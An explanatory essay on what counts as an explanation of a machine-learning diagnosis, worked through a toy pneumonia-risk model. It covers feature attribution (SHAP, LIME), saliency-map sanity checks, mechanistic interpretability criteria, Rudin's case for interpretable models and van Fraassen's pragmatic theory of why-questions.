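# What counts as an explanation of a machine-learning diagnosis, and for whom

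## A diagnostic prediction and the questions people ask about it

A diagnostic model is a computer program that takes information about a patient, such as blood results or a chest X-ray, and estimates what is wrong. Doctors have long used simple ones, risk scores with a handful of terms that anyone can look up. In machine learning, engineers instead produce the program's rules by running a fitting procedure on past patients' records, and often no one can understand the resulting rules. People then ask why the program gave its answer. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that tries to answer this question. Its researchers still disagree about what an answer would have to contain, partly because people mean different things when they ask "why?"

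By the end of 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised 1,430 AI-enabled devices, 331 of them that year, according to *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026). More than three quarters of the authorisations since 2023 were in radiology, where the input is usually an image. These figures do not show how many hospitals use any of the devices.

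### How a learned model works

The standard vocabulary comes from the *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting studies of medical prediction models. A model takes predictors, also called inputs or features, and estimates an outcome. A diagnostic model estimates the probability that a patient has a condition now, while a prognostic model estimates the probability that something will happen later. Researchers call both outputs predictions, even when they concern the present. A prediction may be a label ("pneumonia"), a probability, or a measurement such as the volume of a tumour.

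Engineers begin with a formula that contains adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. They typically run the formula on the records of past patients whose outcomes they know, compare the outputs with what happened, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many such steps they freeze the weights, and the resulting formula is the trained model. Nobody writes in a rule that fluid in the lungs is a sign of pneumonia.

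Whether a person can read the weights depends on the formula. In a simple logistic regression, a standard statistical method, each input has one weight, and a positive weight raises the estimated risk. In a deep neural network, the type behind most image-reading programs, weighted sums feed into further weighted sums through many layers, and a single weight doesn't correspond to anything a doctor has a name for. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* points out that such networks contain millions of parameters, which makes direct inspection impractical. Calling these models black boxes can mislead. Blackman and Veerapen (2025) observe in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* that one can in principle completely describe the inner workings of even the most complex algorithm, but the description would be too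 long and unwieldy for any human to understand.

### A model with two inputs

A small example with invented figures helps separate the different meanings of "why?" Suppose a hospital has a model that estimates the risk of death for people who arrive with pneumonia. Its two yes-or-no inputs are whether the patient's blood oxygen is low and whether the patient has asthma.

| | No asthma | Asthma |
|---|---|---|
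| Oxygen not low | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Low oxygen | 0.25 | 0.15 |

There are only four kinds of patient, so fitting the model amounts to counting how many past patients of each kind died. Of every hundred with low oxygen and asthma, fifteen died. The model gives a patient with inputs x a risk score f(x). The hospital admits the patient if f(x) > λ, where the threshold λ is 0.20, and otherwise sends them home. A patient comes in with low oxygen and asthma. The model returns 0.15, so the hospital sends the patient home.

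Strictly speaking, this is a prognostic model, since the doctor already knows that the patient has pneumonia. It can stand in for a diagnostic model because people ask the same questions about both and its arithmetic is short.

The asthma column should look odd, because asthma is a disease of the airways and yet here it lowers the risk of dying from a lung infection. This is because staff at the invented hospital used to send pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where fewer of them died. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the same pattern in real records.

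### Four things a "why" question can be about

The target of an explanation is the particular thing that someone wants explained. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) notes that it may be one decision, an event, a trained model or a whole application. The patient's case has four such targets.

Someone who asks why the score is 0.15 may want to know how the model computed it. Low oxygen multiplies the risk by 2.5, with or without asthma (0.10 becomes 0.25, and 0.06 becomes 0.15). Asthma multiplies it by 0.6, whatever the oxygen level. So the model starts from 0.10 and computes 0.10 × 2.5 × 0.6 = 0.15. For a model this small, that calculation fully explains how the inputs led to the number.

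The patient's family is more likely to be asking about the disease. A doctor might tell them that bacteria have infected the lower part of one lung, that fluid and white blood cells have filled the air sacs there, and that blood flowing past those sacs picks up too little oxygen. Asthma makes this worse by narrowing the airways. None of this follows from the multiplication. A second patient with viral pneumonia, low oxygen and asthma would have a different illness but get the same score of 0.15 by the same steps. The two accounts even disagree about asthma, which lowers the risk in the calculation but makes the illness worse. The central complaint of *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a long critique of the field, is that the methods by default explain the model and not the world, while words like "reasons" and "decision factors" invite people to hear a claim about the world.

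Another question is whether the doctor should send this patient home because of the score. Under the rule, the patient goes home because 0.15 is below 0.20. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) distinguishes the explanation of a decision, meaning the actual reasons for it, from its justification, meaning good reasons for it. The comparison with 0.20 is the actual reason the patient went home, and it is a bad one. The score predicts deaths among people who get the care that past patients got, which for people with asthma was intensive care. The patient would not get that care at home, so the doctor should admit the patient. Knowing how the score was computed would not have settled this. If the hospital had set its threshold at 0.12, the same multiplication would have led to the patient being admitted.

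High accuracy would not have settled it either, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. In their hypothetical case, a medical centre cuts back on palliative radiotherapy by reserving it for the cancer patients whom a model predicts will live longest. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre withdraws treatment from the people it would have helped. They die sooner, as the model predicted. The model separates the two groups at least as well after the change as before, so the new policy would look like a success to anyone who monitored only that measure.

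A hospital manager or a regulator may be asking how engineers built and tested the model. Suppose they fitted it to one hospital's records and then checked it on records they had held back from the same hospital. They found it well calibrated, meaning that its estimates matched outcomes. For example, about fifteen in a hundred of the patients it scored at 0.15 died. They did not test what happens when a hospital uses the scores to send people home. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, call such an account an institutional explanation. It covers the design choices, the tests, the plan for later audits and the values built into the system, and it is meant to give a medical professional grounds for relying on the model or declining to. It also covers the choice of 0.20 as the threshold, because that choice depends partly on which mistakes are judged to be worse.

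This history includes the intensive care, but the model has no input for it. That is why Arbelaez Ossa, Starke and colleagues (2022), in *Re-focusing explainability in medicine*, conclude from the real study that describing the mathematical model may not be enough to understand its behaviour, and that one also has to know where the data came from. But the history cannot replace the other answers. A different model with the same four outputs would pass the same tests but might calculate those outputs differently. The test record does not show which microbe is in this patient's lungs. The doctor needs to know about the intensive care to decide well, but that fact does not settle the decision. It would still be true if every bed were full and the doctor had to choose between bad options.

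### Accounts of the computation

Most of the technical work in XAI concerns the model's computation, and it comes with some vocabulary of its own.

An explanation can cover one prediction (a local explanation) or the whole model (a global explanation). In the notation of *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), f is the model, x is one patient's inputs and e is a method of explanation, so e(f(x)) is a local explanation and e(f) is a global one. For the patient sent home, e(f(x)) is the product 0.10 × 2.5 × 0.6, and e(f) is the table of four risks. A doctor can learn from the product that asthma lowered this patient's score. The table shows that asthma lowers the score of every patient who has it, which looks much more like a fault in the data than a quirk of one case.

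The pneumonia model is also an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to read how it reaches its predictions. It needs no separate method to explain it, because the model is its own explanation (e = f). Suppose the hospital replaces it with a neural network that returns the same four risks using ten thousand weights, which no one can read. An engineer can run the network on the patient's inputs with asthma switched off, get 0.25 instead of 0.15, and report that asthma lowered the score by 0.10. That report is a post-hoc explanation, one that a separate method produces after the prediction for a model people cannot read directly.

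With two yes-or-no inputs, the post-hoc method needs only four runs to recover the entire table of inputs and outputs, though it doesn't examine how the ten thousand weights produce those outputs. Forty yes-or-no inputs would allow about a trillion combinations, and a chest X-ray has far more inputs than that. Methods for real models therefore sample and approximate, and an approximation can be wrong about the model it is supposed to describe.

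An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what in the model produced the prediction, and plausible if a person finds it convincing. For example, the text beside the patient's score might read, "Low oxygen and asthma both strain the lungs, which raises the risk." Most doctors would find this convincing, but it is unfaithful because asthma lowered the score from 0.25. A faithful explanation would be that asthma cut the estimated risk by two fifths, but most doctors would think something had gone wrong if they read that.

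*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, warns that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or the reverse. It finds the first case more worrying, because a clinician cannot tell such an explanation from a faithful one just by looking at it. In the example, the faithful explanation might have led the doctor to ask about the asthma, while the plausible one would have made it easier to send the patient home.

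### The dispute

Each of the four answers can be true, and each is useful to someone. People disagree about which of them should count as an explanation of the diagnosis.

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* defines an explanation as a presentation of aspects of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms a human can understand. By that definition the multiplication is an explanation, while the infected lung belongs to medicine and the test record to documentation. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, ask more of a medical explanation. They think it must inform treatment and justify decisions, and it is hard to see how a factor of 0.6 could do either for this patient. Theunissen and Browning would start with the institution, because they think accuracy scores and post-hoc explanations help a doctor only once the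 doctor has grounds to rely on the people who built and deployed the system. They are partly answering the philosopher Alex London, who holds that careful testing matters more than any explanation.

Researchers also disagree about whether what counts as an explanation depends on who is asking. A widely used definition in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) begins "Given an audience". *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) defines a good explanation by its fit with what the recipient already has in mind, which varies with the recipient's goal and circumstances, and concludes that producing one is for now an ill-defined problem. Räz, Pahud De Mortanges and Reyes (2025), in *Explainable AI in medicine*, go further and hold that accurate, relevant information does not explain at all if the person cannot understand it. Freiesleben and König disagree, treating what counts as an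 explanation of a phenomenon as a conceptual question that can be settled without studies on people, though they think such studies are needed to determine which explanation is good for a given person. If they are right, 0.10 × 2.5 × 0.6 explains the score to everybody, though it may be useful only to an engineer. If the audience belongs in the definition, the same calculation explains the score to the engineer but not to a patient who cannot understand it.

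## Explanation as a true account of what the model computed

Many XAI researchers hold that an explanation of a prediction must first be faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what the model did. In their view, being short, clear and medically sensible doesn't matter if the explanation is unfaithful.

The best argument for this view is that a convincing explanation can stay the same when the model changes. Suppose the hospital in the pneumonia example installs a new model in which asthma raises the score. A correct description of the old model would be wrong about the new one. But the screen could still show the sentence "Low oxygen and asthma both strain the lungs, which raises the risk." Doctors would find it equally convincing with either model, although it was false of the old one and only happens to be true of the new one, so nobody could tell from it which model was running.

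People find an account plausible largely because it fits what they already believe. If developers select explanations for plausibility, they therefore tend to filter out those that would show a model has learned something doctors would reject, which is what a doctor most needs to know. An engineer repairing the model also needs a faithful account, because a false belief about what it computes will lead to repairs in the wrong place. A faithful account may still not be enough for either of them.

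### Four conditions, and a ranking

A detailed version of the view comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a neural network produces its outputs, step by internal step. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that a network that performs well on new cases must have formed some internal structure during training, and that researchers can discover this structure instead of inventing stories that fit the outputs. They set four conditions for a valid explanation of this kind.

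- **Model-level:** it concerns the network itself and leaves aside the larger system around it. The hospital's threshold of 0.20 belongs to that larger system, so "the patient went home because 0.15 is below 0.20" falls outside.
- **Ontic:** it refers only to things that really exist in the model. Their example of a failure is a pen that falls off a desk because the aether pushed it.
- **Causal-mechanistic:** it gives an unbroken chain of steps from input to output. A correlation does not qualify, and neither does a purpose, such as "the heart exists to pump blood".
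- **Falsifiable:** it yields predictions that a test could prove wrong.

For the original pneumonia model, the product 0.10 × 2.5 × 0.6 meets all four conditions, because the model multiplies those numbers. Now suppose someone offers the same product as an explanation of the neural network that computes the same four risks with ten thousand weights. The product gives the same risk as the network for every patient, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behavioural faithfulness. Their stricter standard, explanatory faithfulness, requires the intermediate steps of the explanation to match the intermediate values inside the network, layer by layer. The network might have four separate detectors, one for each kind of patient, and nothing that corresponds to multiplying by 0.6. The product would then predict the network's outputs perfectly but misdescribe how the network computes them.

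An engineer can always give an explanatorily faithful account by writing down every multiplication and addition that the network performs on this patient's inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such a trace the straightforward explanation and note that it amounts to a formal proof that f(x) = y, here that f(x) = 0.15. It refers only to real parts of the model, it skips no step, and anyone with enough patience can check it, so it seems to meet all four conditions. But they think it is usually a bad explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. A doctor who worked through ten thousand lines of arithmetic would learn only that the output is 0.15, which they already knew.

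Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, therefore add a second stage, in which researchers rank the valid explanations by "explanatory virtues", properties borrowed from the philosophy of science that are supposed to make an explanation more likely to be true. They list more than a dozen and treat three as the most important for choosing between explanations. One is simplicity, which they measure in several ways, including description length. Another is fruitfulness, the ability to predict data not used to build the explanation. The third is being hard to vary, which means that small edits make the explanation worse. They score an explanation E as log Acc(E) − k(E), where Acc(E) is how probable E makes the observed data and k(E) measures how complex E is. If E is hard to vary, every small edit to it lowers this score.

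The trace is low in this ranking because it is as long as the network's own calculation and covers only one patient. The product, if valid, ranks much higher because the same two factors also give the scores of the other three kinds of patient.

Validity alone would not settle every dispute between explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two research groups that studied the same algorithmic task and gave apparently valid but contradictory explanations of the same model's mechanism. The most promising tool they discuss is the compact proof, in which researchers use an explanation to prove that the model's accuracy is at least a certain level. A better explanation gives a shorter proof or a higher guaranteed accuracy. The full trace corresponds to proof by brute force, which gives a tight guarantee but is extremely long. Nobody yet knows how to make compact proofs informative for much larger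 models, so this standard would be very hard to meet for a real diagnostic network.

### Dividing a score among the inputs

Developers of medical models usually settle for a feature attribution, which is easier to produce and gives each input a number for its share in the prediction. The best-known method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), adapts Lloyd Shapley's proposal from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. It treats the inputs as the team and the prediction as the winnings.

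The first step is to choose a baseline, a case to compare the patient with. Let v(S) be the model's output when the inputs in the set S have the patient's values and all the others have the baseline's values. If there are n inputs, the Shapley value of input j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out j. The second bracket is the change in the output when j joins the inputs already in S. The first bracket is a weight, and it has the effect of averaging that change over every order in which the inputs could join.

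Two inputs have only two possible orders, each with a weight of one half. The patient with low oxygen and asthma scores 0.15, and the baseline patient, who has neither condition, scores 0.10.

| Order | Change when low oxygen joins | Change when asthma joins |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen first | 0.10 to 0.25, +0.15 | 0.25 to 0.15, −0.10 |
| Asthma first | 0.06 to 0.15, +0.09 | 0.10 to 0.06, −0.04 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +0.12 | −0.07 |

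The two values add up to +0.05, which takes the baseline's 0.10 to the patient's 0.15. The values always sum to the model's output minus its output for the baseline, a property that Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) call completeness in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*.

Both numbers are correct, but they describe the model's outputs, not its steps. The pneumonia model does not add 0.12 at any step. A program that looked up the four risks in a table would have the same Shapley values, so by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard these values are behaviourally faithful at best.

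They also depend on the baseline. Suppose the same patient is compared with someone who has low oxygen but no asthma and scores 0.25. Asthma now gets −0.10 and low oxygen gets zero, because only asthma differs between the two. The model still uses oxygen, since restoring this patient's oxygen would cut the score from 0.15 to 0.06, so it would be wrong to read the zero as showing that oxygen has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues found a similar misreading in a published study of eligibility rules for cancer trials, which took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on patients' survival. That inference does not hold in general.

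### Methods that disagree about one patient

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many altered copies of the case, runs the black box on each, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. It then fits a simple linear formula to the weighted results and uses the formula's coefficients as the explanation.

For the pneumonia patient there are only four possible copies, so one can do a simple version of the calculation by hand. If all four count equally, the coefficients are +0.12 for low oxygen and −0.07 for asthma, the same as the first set of Shapley values. If each altered input divides a copy's weight by 100, the coefficients become roughly +0.09 and −0.10.

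| Method | Low oxygen | Asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley, compared with neither condition | +0.12 | −0.07 |
| Shapley, compared with low oxygen alone | 0 | −0.10 |
| LIME, all copies count equally | +0.12 | −0.07 |
| LIME, nearest copies count most | +0.09 | −0.10 |

Low oxygen is the more important input in two rows and asthma in the other two. All four rows describe the same model, and the arithmetic is correct in each. They differ because "share in the prediction" has no single meaning when the effect of one input depends on another. Here, asthma lowers the score by 0.04 for a patient with normal oxygen and by 0.10 for a patient with low oxygen. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, hold more generally that explanations of the same decision are almost never unique, which leaves open what would make one better than another.

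Attributions also blur the difference between sufficient and necessary inputs. An input is sufficient if it settles the decision whatever the other inputs are, and necessary if changing it alone would change the decision. For the patient sent home, asthma is sufficient because every patient with asthma scores below 0.20, and necessary because without it this patient would have scored 0.25 and stayed in hospital. Low oxygen is neither, yet it has the larger number in the first row of the table.

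A factor can also be sufficient for a decision without being necessary. A patient with asthma and normal oxygen scores 0.06 and goes home. Asthma is sufficient for that, and so is normal oxygen, since no patient with normal oxygen scores above 0.10. Neither is necessary, because the patient would still go home if only one of them changed. Someone who asks why this patient went home could fairly get two answers if a reason has to be sufficient, or none if it has to be necessary.

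### Saliency maps and randomised networks

In an image, every pixel is an input, and developers usually draw the attributions as a coloured overlay called a saliency map. The simplest kind uses the gradient, ∂S/∂x, where S is the score for a diagnosis and x is the image. For each pixel, the gradient measures how much the score would change if the pixel became very slightly brighter. Gradient maps look speckled, and researchers have devised many variants. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the network, which makes a more attractive picture. Grad-CAM works from the network's last convolutional layer and gives a coarser map. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image, often a black one, to the real image.

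For several years people judged these methods largely by how sensible the maps looked. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether the maps depended on the model at all. They replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and redrew the maps at each stage. This destroys everything the network has learned, so a map that describes the learned computation should change a great deal. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change. Guided Backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, produced nearly the same maps from a fully randomized network as from the trained one.

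In a second test they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted parts of the image that a viewer might take for evidence. Adebayo and colleagues argued that if a map stays the same after someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, it cannot have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses. They also showed that an edge detector, a program that traces outlines and uses no trained model, produces images that closely resemble some saliency maps.

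The results for Integrated Gradients were harder to classify. The outline of a bird remained visible even with many layers randomised, which suggested that the method failed, but the positive and negative values became unrelated to the originals almost immediately, which suggested that it passed.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that some of the failures came from the choice of images. If a photograph contains only one centred object, even a random network may respond mostly to that object, so similar maps from the trained and random networks are weak evidence against the method. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks without this problem, including one in which a network received two pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. On this task, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the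 trained network and both pictures for the random one, so it passed the test it had failed in 2018. They accept that a map that does not depend on the model cannot explain it, but they worry that the test, done carefully, excludes too few methods to help anyone choose between them.

Passing the randomisation test, which checks whether a saliency map changes when the network's weights are randomised, is only weak evidence that the map is accurate. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method ought to meet. *SUNY* (2023), which presents a saliency method based on necessity and sufficiency, reports that the method's maps changed significantly under randomisation. This shows that the maps depend on the weights, but not that they correctly describe what the weights do, and a map that passes the test can still miss the lesion.

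Newer methods have the same problem. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activity inside a network as a combination of a few "features", each of which ideally stands for one concept that a person can name. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied sparse autoencoders to language models of up to about seven billion parameters and to copies of them with random weights. In many settings, the features from the random copies scored about as well for interpretability as those from the trained models. Features from the random copies differed in that they tended to respond to single words or word fragments, but the standard scores did not capture this difference.

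Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the tool instead of the model. An autoencoder with parts frozen at random values still scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for a fully trained one. On artificial data with known features, three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, even though the reconstructions accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. These studies concern language models and artificial data, not diagnostic systems. They matter here because the ontic condition requires an explanation to name real parts of the model, and people can evidently give convincing names to parts that training did not create.

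### What an attribution cannot reveal

A doctor who sees a positive number beside an input will probably infer that raising the input would raise the score. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this inference can be no better than a guess for any method that is complete, in the sense given earlier, and linear. Linear here means that if a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input's share depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

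Suppose a model estimates the risk of death from a single input, blood oxygen saturation. The baseline is a saturation of 97 per cent, with a risk of 0.10, and the patient is at 88 per cent, with a risk of 0.15. Completeness forces the attribution to equal the difference in risk, +0.05, whatever the shape of the risk curve between or beyond those two points. As saturation drops below 88 per cent, the risk might keep rising in one model, while in another it might already be falling because the sickest patients in the records went to intensive care. Since the attribution is +0.05 in both models, the doctor cannot tell from it whether a further drop would raise this patient's score.

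In the general proof, the doctor must use only the attribution to decide between two ways the model might behave near this patient. The proof treats this decision as a diagnostic test, with a sensitivity and a specificity. Bilodeau and colleagues show that any decision rule's guaranteed specificity is at most one minus its guaranteed sensitivity, which is what a coin toss achieves. The proof requires inputs that take more than a few values and a family of models flexible enough to include ordinary neural networks, so it does not apply to the pneumonia model, which has only two yes-or-no inputs.

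This is a worst-case result, so the methods might do better on networks trained on real data. The same researchers tested this by training ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients stayed close to chance in almost all the experiments, both at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output and at identifying the inputs to which the output was sensitive. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to chance on images.

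One way to check what a model computed is to state the question precisely and then run the model many times. Suppose a hospital worries that a network relies on a watermark on its X-rays. If the watermark is ten pixels and the model's output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence on the watermark more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. A computer can do that easily, though each new question needs new runs.

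Retraining causes a different problem. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider models with overlapping inputs, such as two measurements of the same quantity. Engineers often retrain a model from a different random starting point, and one version may then rely more on the first measurement while another relies more on the second, with equal accuracy. A ranking of the inputs that stays the same for both versions is therefore unfaithful to one of them, unless it ranks the two measurements as tied. Caraker and colleagues proved that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete under these conditions, where "complete" now means that it ranks every pair of inputs. They checked the proof by computer and found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets.

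These theorems all assume that an explanation should be faithful, so none of them is an argument against requiring it. A Shapley value is a true statement about a model. The errors arise when people infer from it how the model would respond to a change or which measurement matters for the disease.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018) draws a stricter conclusion from the same demand in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, which provide their own explanations, instead of explaining black boxes.

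She writes that "Explanations must be wrong," and by an explanation she means a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. If the imitation matched the black box on every input, the hospital could use the readable version and throw the original away. Otherwise, it is wrong about the black box's output for some patients. An imitation that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time is wrong for one patient in ten, and the doctor has no way of knowing which one.

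An imitation can also match a model's answers while relying on different information. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its outputs, found that race helped to predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS might use only age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in the data. The hospital could make the same mistake if nearly every patient with asthma carries an inhaler. An imitation that uses inhalers would then track the pneumonia score very well, even though the original model has no input for inhalers. Rudin would call such imitations summaries of predictions rather than explanations.

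She adds that saliency maps show at most where a network is looking and leave out what it does with that part of the image. In one of her illustrations, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog look essentially alike.

Her main argument works well against imitations meant to cover every case, but less well against narrower statements. "With asthma switched off, this patient's score would have been 0.25" is true of the network, even though it covers only one patient and leaves a great deal out. By Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard, she is also too quick to treat matching the model as being equal to it, because two models can agree on every input and compute their answers differently. A hospital could therefore replace the black box with a perfect imitation without learning how the black box worked.

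This hardly matters to the hospital, which would then have a readable model with the same outputs and no reason to keep the other. In practice, the readable model has to be accurate enough. Rudin says that it usually can be when the data consist of meaningful measurements, and that she has yet to meet a high-stakes problem that required a black box. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts new arrests as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. She grants that images are harder. Deep learning has brought large gains there, and it is much less clear what "interpretable" would mean for a model whose inputs are pixels. She also says that the word cannot have a single definition across fields.

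### The asthma pattern in real records

The pneumonia example simplifies a real case that Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. In the 1990s, a research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network did best, scoring 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression scored 0.77. But other researchers on the project had used the same records to train a program that produces readable rules, and one rule was that asthma lowers the risk of death.

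As in the example, the pattern arose because patients with asthma had usually gone straight to intensive care. The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern, since it had learned from the same patients. They could have corrected for asthma, but they worried that the network might contain similar patterns that nobody had noticed, so they decided not to use it on patients.

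Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a more flexible kind of readable model. It adds up one curve for each input and a limited number of terms for pairs of inputs, each of which a person can inspect as a graph. On the records of about 14,000 patients, it predicted deaths about as well as the best unreadable methods they tried. The graphs showed the asthma pattern, along with lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason. Because the model is a sum, an expert can delete or redraw one graph without changing the others.

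The same repair is easy in the pneumonia example. Changing the factor for asthma from 0.6 to 1 raises the patient's score to 0.10 × 2.5 × 1 = 0.25, which is above the threshold, so the hospital admits the patient. The right factor is probably higher than 1, but no one can estimate it from the records, because they contain hardly any patients with asthma who went without intensive care.

This case is strong evidence that a faithful account can reveal a danger that accuracy scores do not show. Testing the network on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the danger, because the rule would have made those predictions more accurate. The case is weaker evidence for Rudin's further claim that the model itself must be readable. A correct attribution for the neural network would also have put a negative number beside asthma, though someone would have had to think to look at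 it and have grounds to trust it. With either a readable model or an attribution, the researchers would still have needed the project's doctors to tell them about intensive care.

### Accounts that are too long, and accounts that people misread

The computational trace is faithful but can be useless to a person, and other kinds of model have the same problem as neural networks. Mattioli and colleagues think that a complete explanation would have to include the whole model and its training data, which people could not usually take in even if the model were interpretable. Any account that a doctor can follow has to leave things out. Rudin answers that engineers should build models with few parts, citing the old finding that people can keep about seven things in mind at once. Caruana and colleagues' model had dozens of graphs. A doctor can read any one of them in a few seconds but would struggle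 to keep in mind all those that apply to one patient.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi answer that an explanation can compress the computation, leaving out some steps but keeping the structure that produces the output, at whatever precision the reader needs. This assumes that people can understand that structure. They call the assumption Explanatory Optimism and acknowledge that they don't argue for it. If a diagnostic network relied mainly on patterns for which people have no concepts and could form none, people could not understand any faithful account of it.

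People can also draw false medical conclusions from a model even when they can see exactly what it computes. A junior doctor who sees the factor of 0.6 might conclude that asthma protects the lungs. Overlapping inputs can lead to a subtler mistake. If a simple model contains two measurements of blood oxygen, the fitting procedure may give one a large weight and the other a small weight in the opposite direction, to correct for an overshoot. The model does use the second weight, but a reader would be wrong to infer from it that low oxygen is good for patients.

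Someone who puts faithfulness first can reply that these readers have confused the model with the disease and should be told more, such as where the records came from. A doctor who misreads a true account can still find the mistake by rereading it, whereas rereading a false one only confirms the error. This is a good reply, but it means that the true account was not enough by itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also concede that the best explanation depends on the concepts a person already has and on what they want to do with it. An engineer looking for a fault may need the layer-by-layer values, while the doctor at the bedside may need only the fact that asthma lowered the score. On their view, the audience helps determine which faithful explanation is best, but not which explanations are faithful.

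## Explanation as an answer to one person's question

The pragmatic view treats an explanation as an answer to a question, and whether a statement answers a question depends on who is asking and what they want to find out. If an engineer gives the patient's family a faithful account of the score, 0.10 × 2.5 × 0.6, but they still don't know why the patient is going home, then on this view the engineer has not given them an explanation.

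The philosopher John Passmore wrote in 1962, "Everything depends, then, on what I know and what I want to know." If an adult asks why Jones died, "All men are mortal" is true but doesn't explain his death, because the adult already knew that. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, quote this passage and restate it in terms of epistemic interests, meaning interests in gaining a particular piece of knowledge. They add that a deeper answer is not always better. If a patient asks why they have lung cancer, "probably because you smoked heavily for years" can be a good answer, even though the doctor could also have described mutations in lung cells.

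### The parts of a why-question

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, developed the idea into a formal theory. He identifies a why-question with three things:

Q = ⟨Pₖ, X, R⟩

Pₖ is the topic, the statement that the person wants explained. X is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes the topic. R is the relevance relation, which determines what kind of fact can count as a reason.

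If the topic is that the pneumonia patient's score is 0.15, the answer changes with the contrast class, even for the same patient and model.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why 0.15 rather than 0.25? | The patient has asthma. |
| Why 0.15 rather than 0.06? | The patient has low oxygen. |
| Why 0.15 rather than 0.10? | Low oxygen raised the score and asthma lowered it by less. |

This also explains why the Shapley values changed with the baseline. A baseline is a contrast, and the method requires one whether or not the person asking had that contrast in mind.

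The relation R can vary while the topic and the contrast stay fixed. Van Fraassen's example is the question why blood circulates through the body. "Because the heart pumps it" and "to bring oxygen to the tissues" are both good answers, but for people who want different kinds of reason. Suppose three people ask why the hospital sent the patient home rather than admitting them. One wants to know which input made the difference, and the answer is asthma. Another wants to know how the model came to treat asthma that way, and the answer is that past patients with asthma went to intensive care. The patient's daughter wants a good reason for the decision, but there isn't one.

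R can even reverse the direction of an explanation. The height of a tower normally explains the length of its shadow. In van Fraassen's story, a man builds a tower exactly high enough for its shadow to reach a certain terrace every evening, so the shadow explains the height. Similarly, the threshold of 0.20 explains why the hospital admits about thirty pneumonia patients a week, but if the managers chose 0.20 because they had thirty beds, the thirty admissions explain the threshold.

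An answer has the form "Pₖ, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". Anyone who gives it claims that the topic is true, that the alternatives are false, that A is true and, by saying "because", that A is relevant in the sense R. A question therefore has presuppositions, and sometimes the right response is to reject one of them. If a junior doctor asks why asthma protects people with pneumonia, the topic is false, and a colleague should say so instead of looking for a mechanism.

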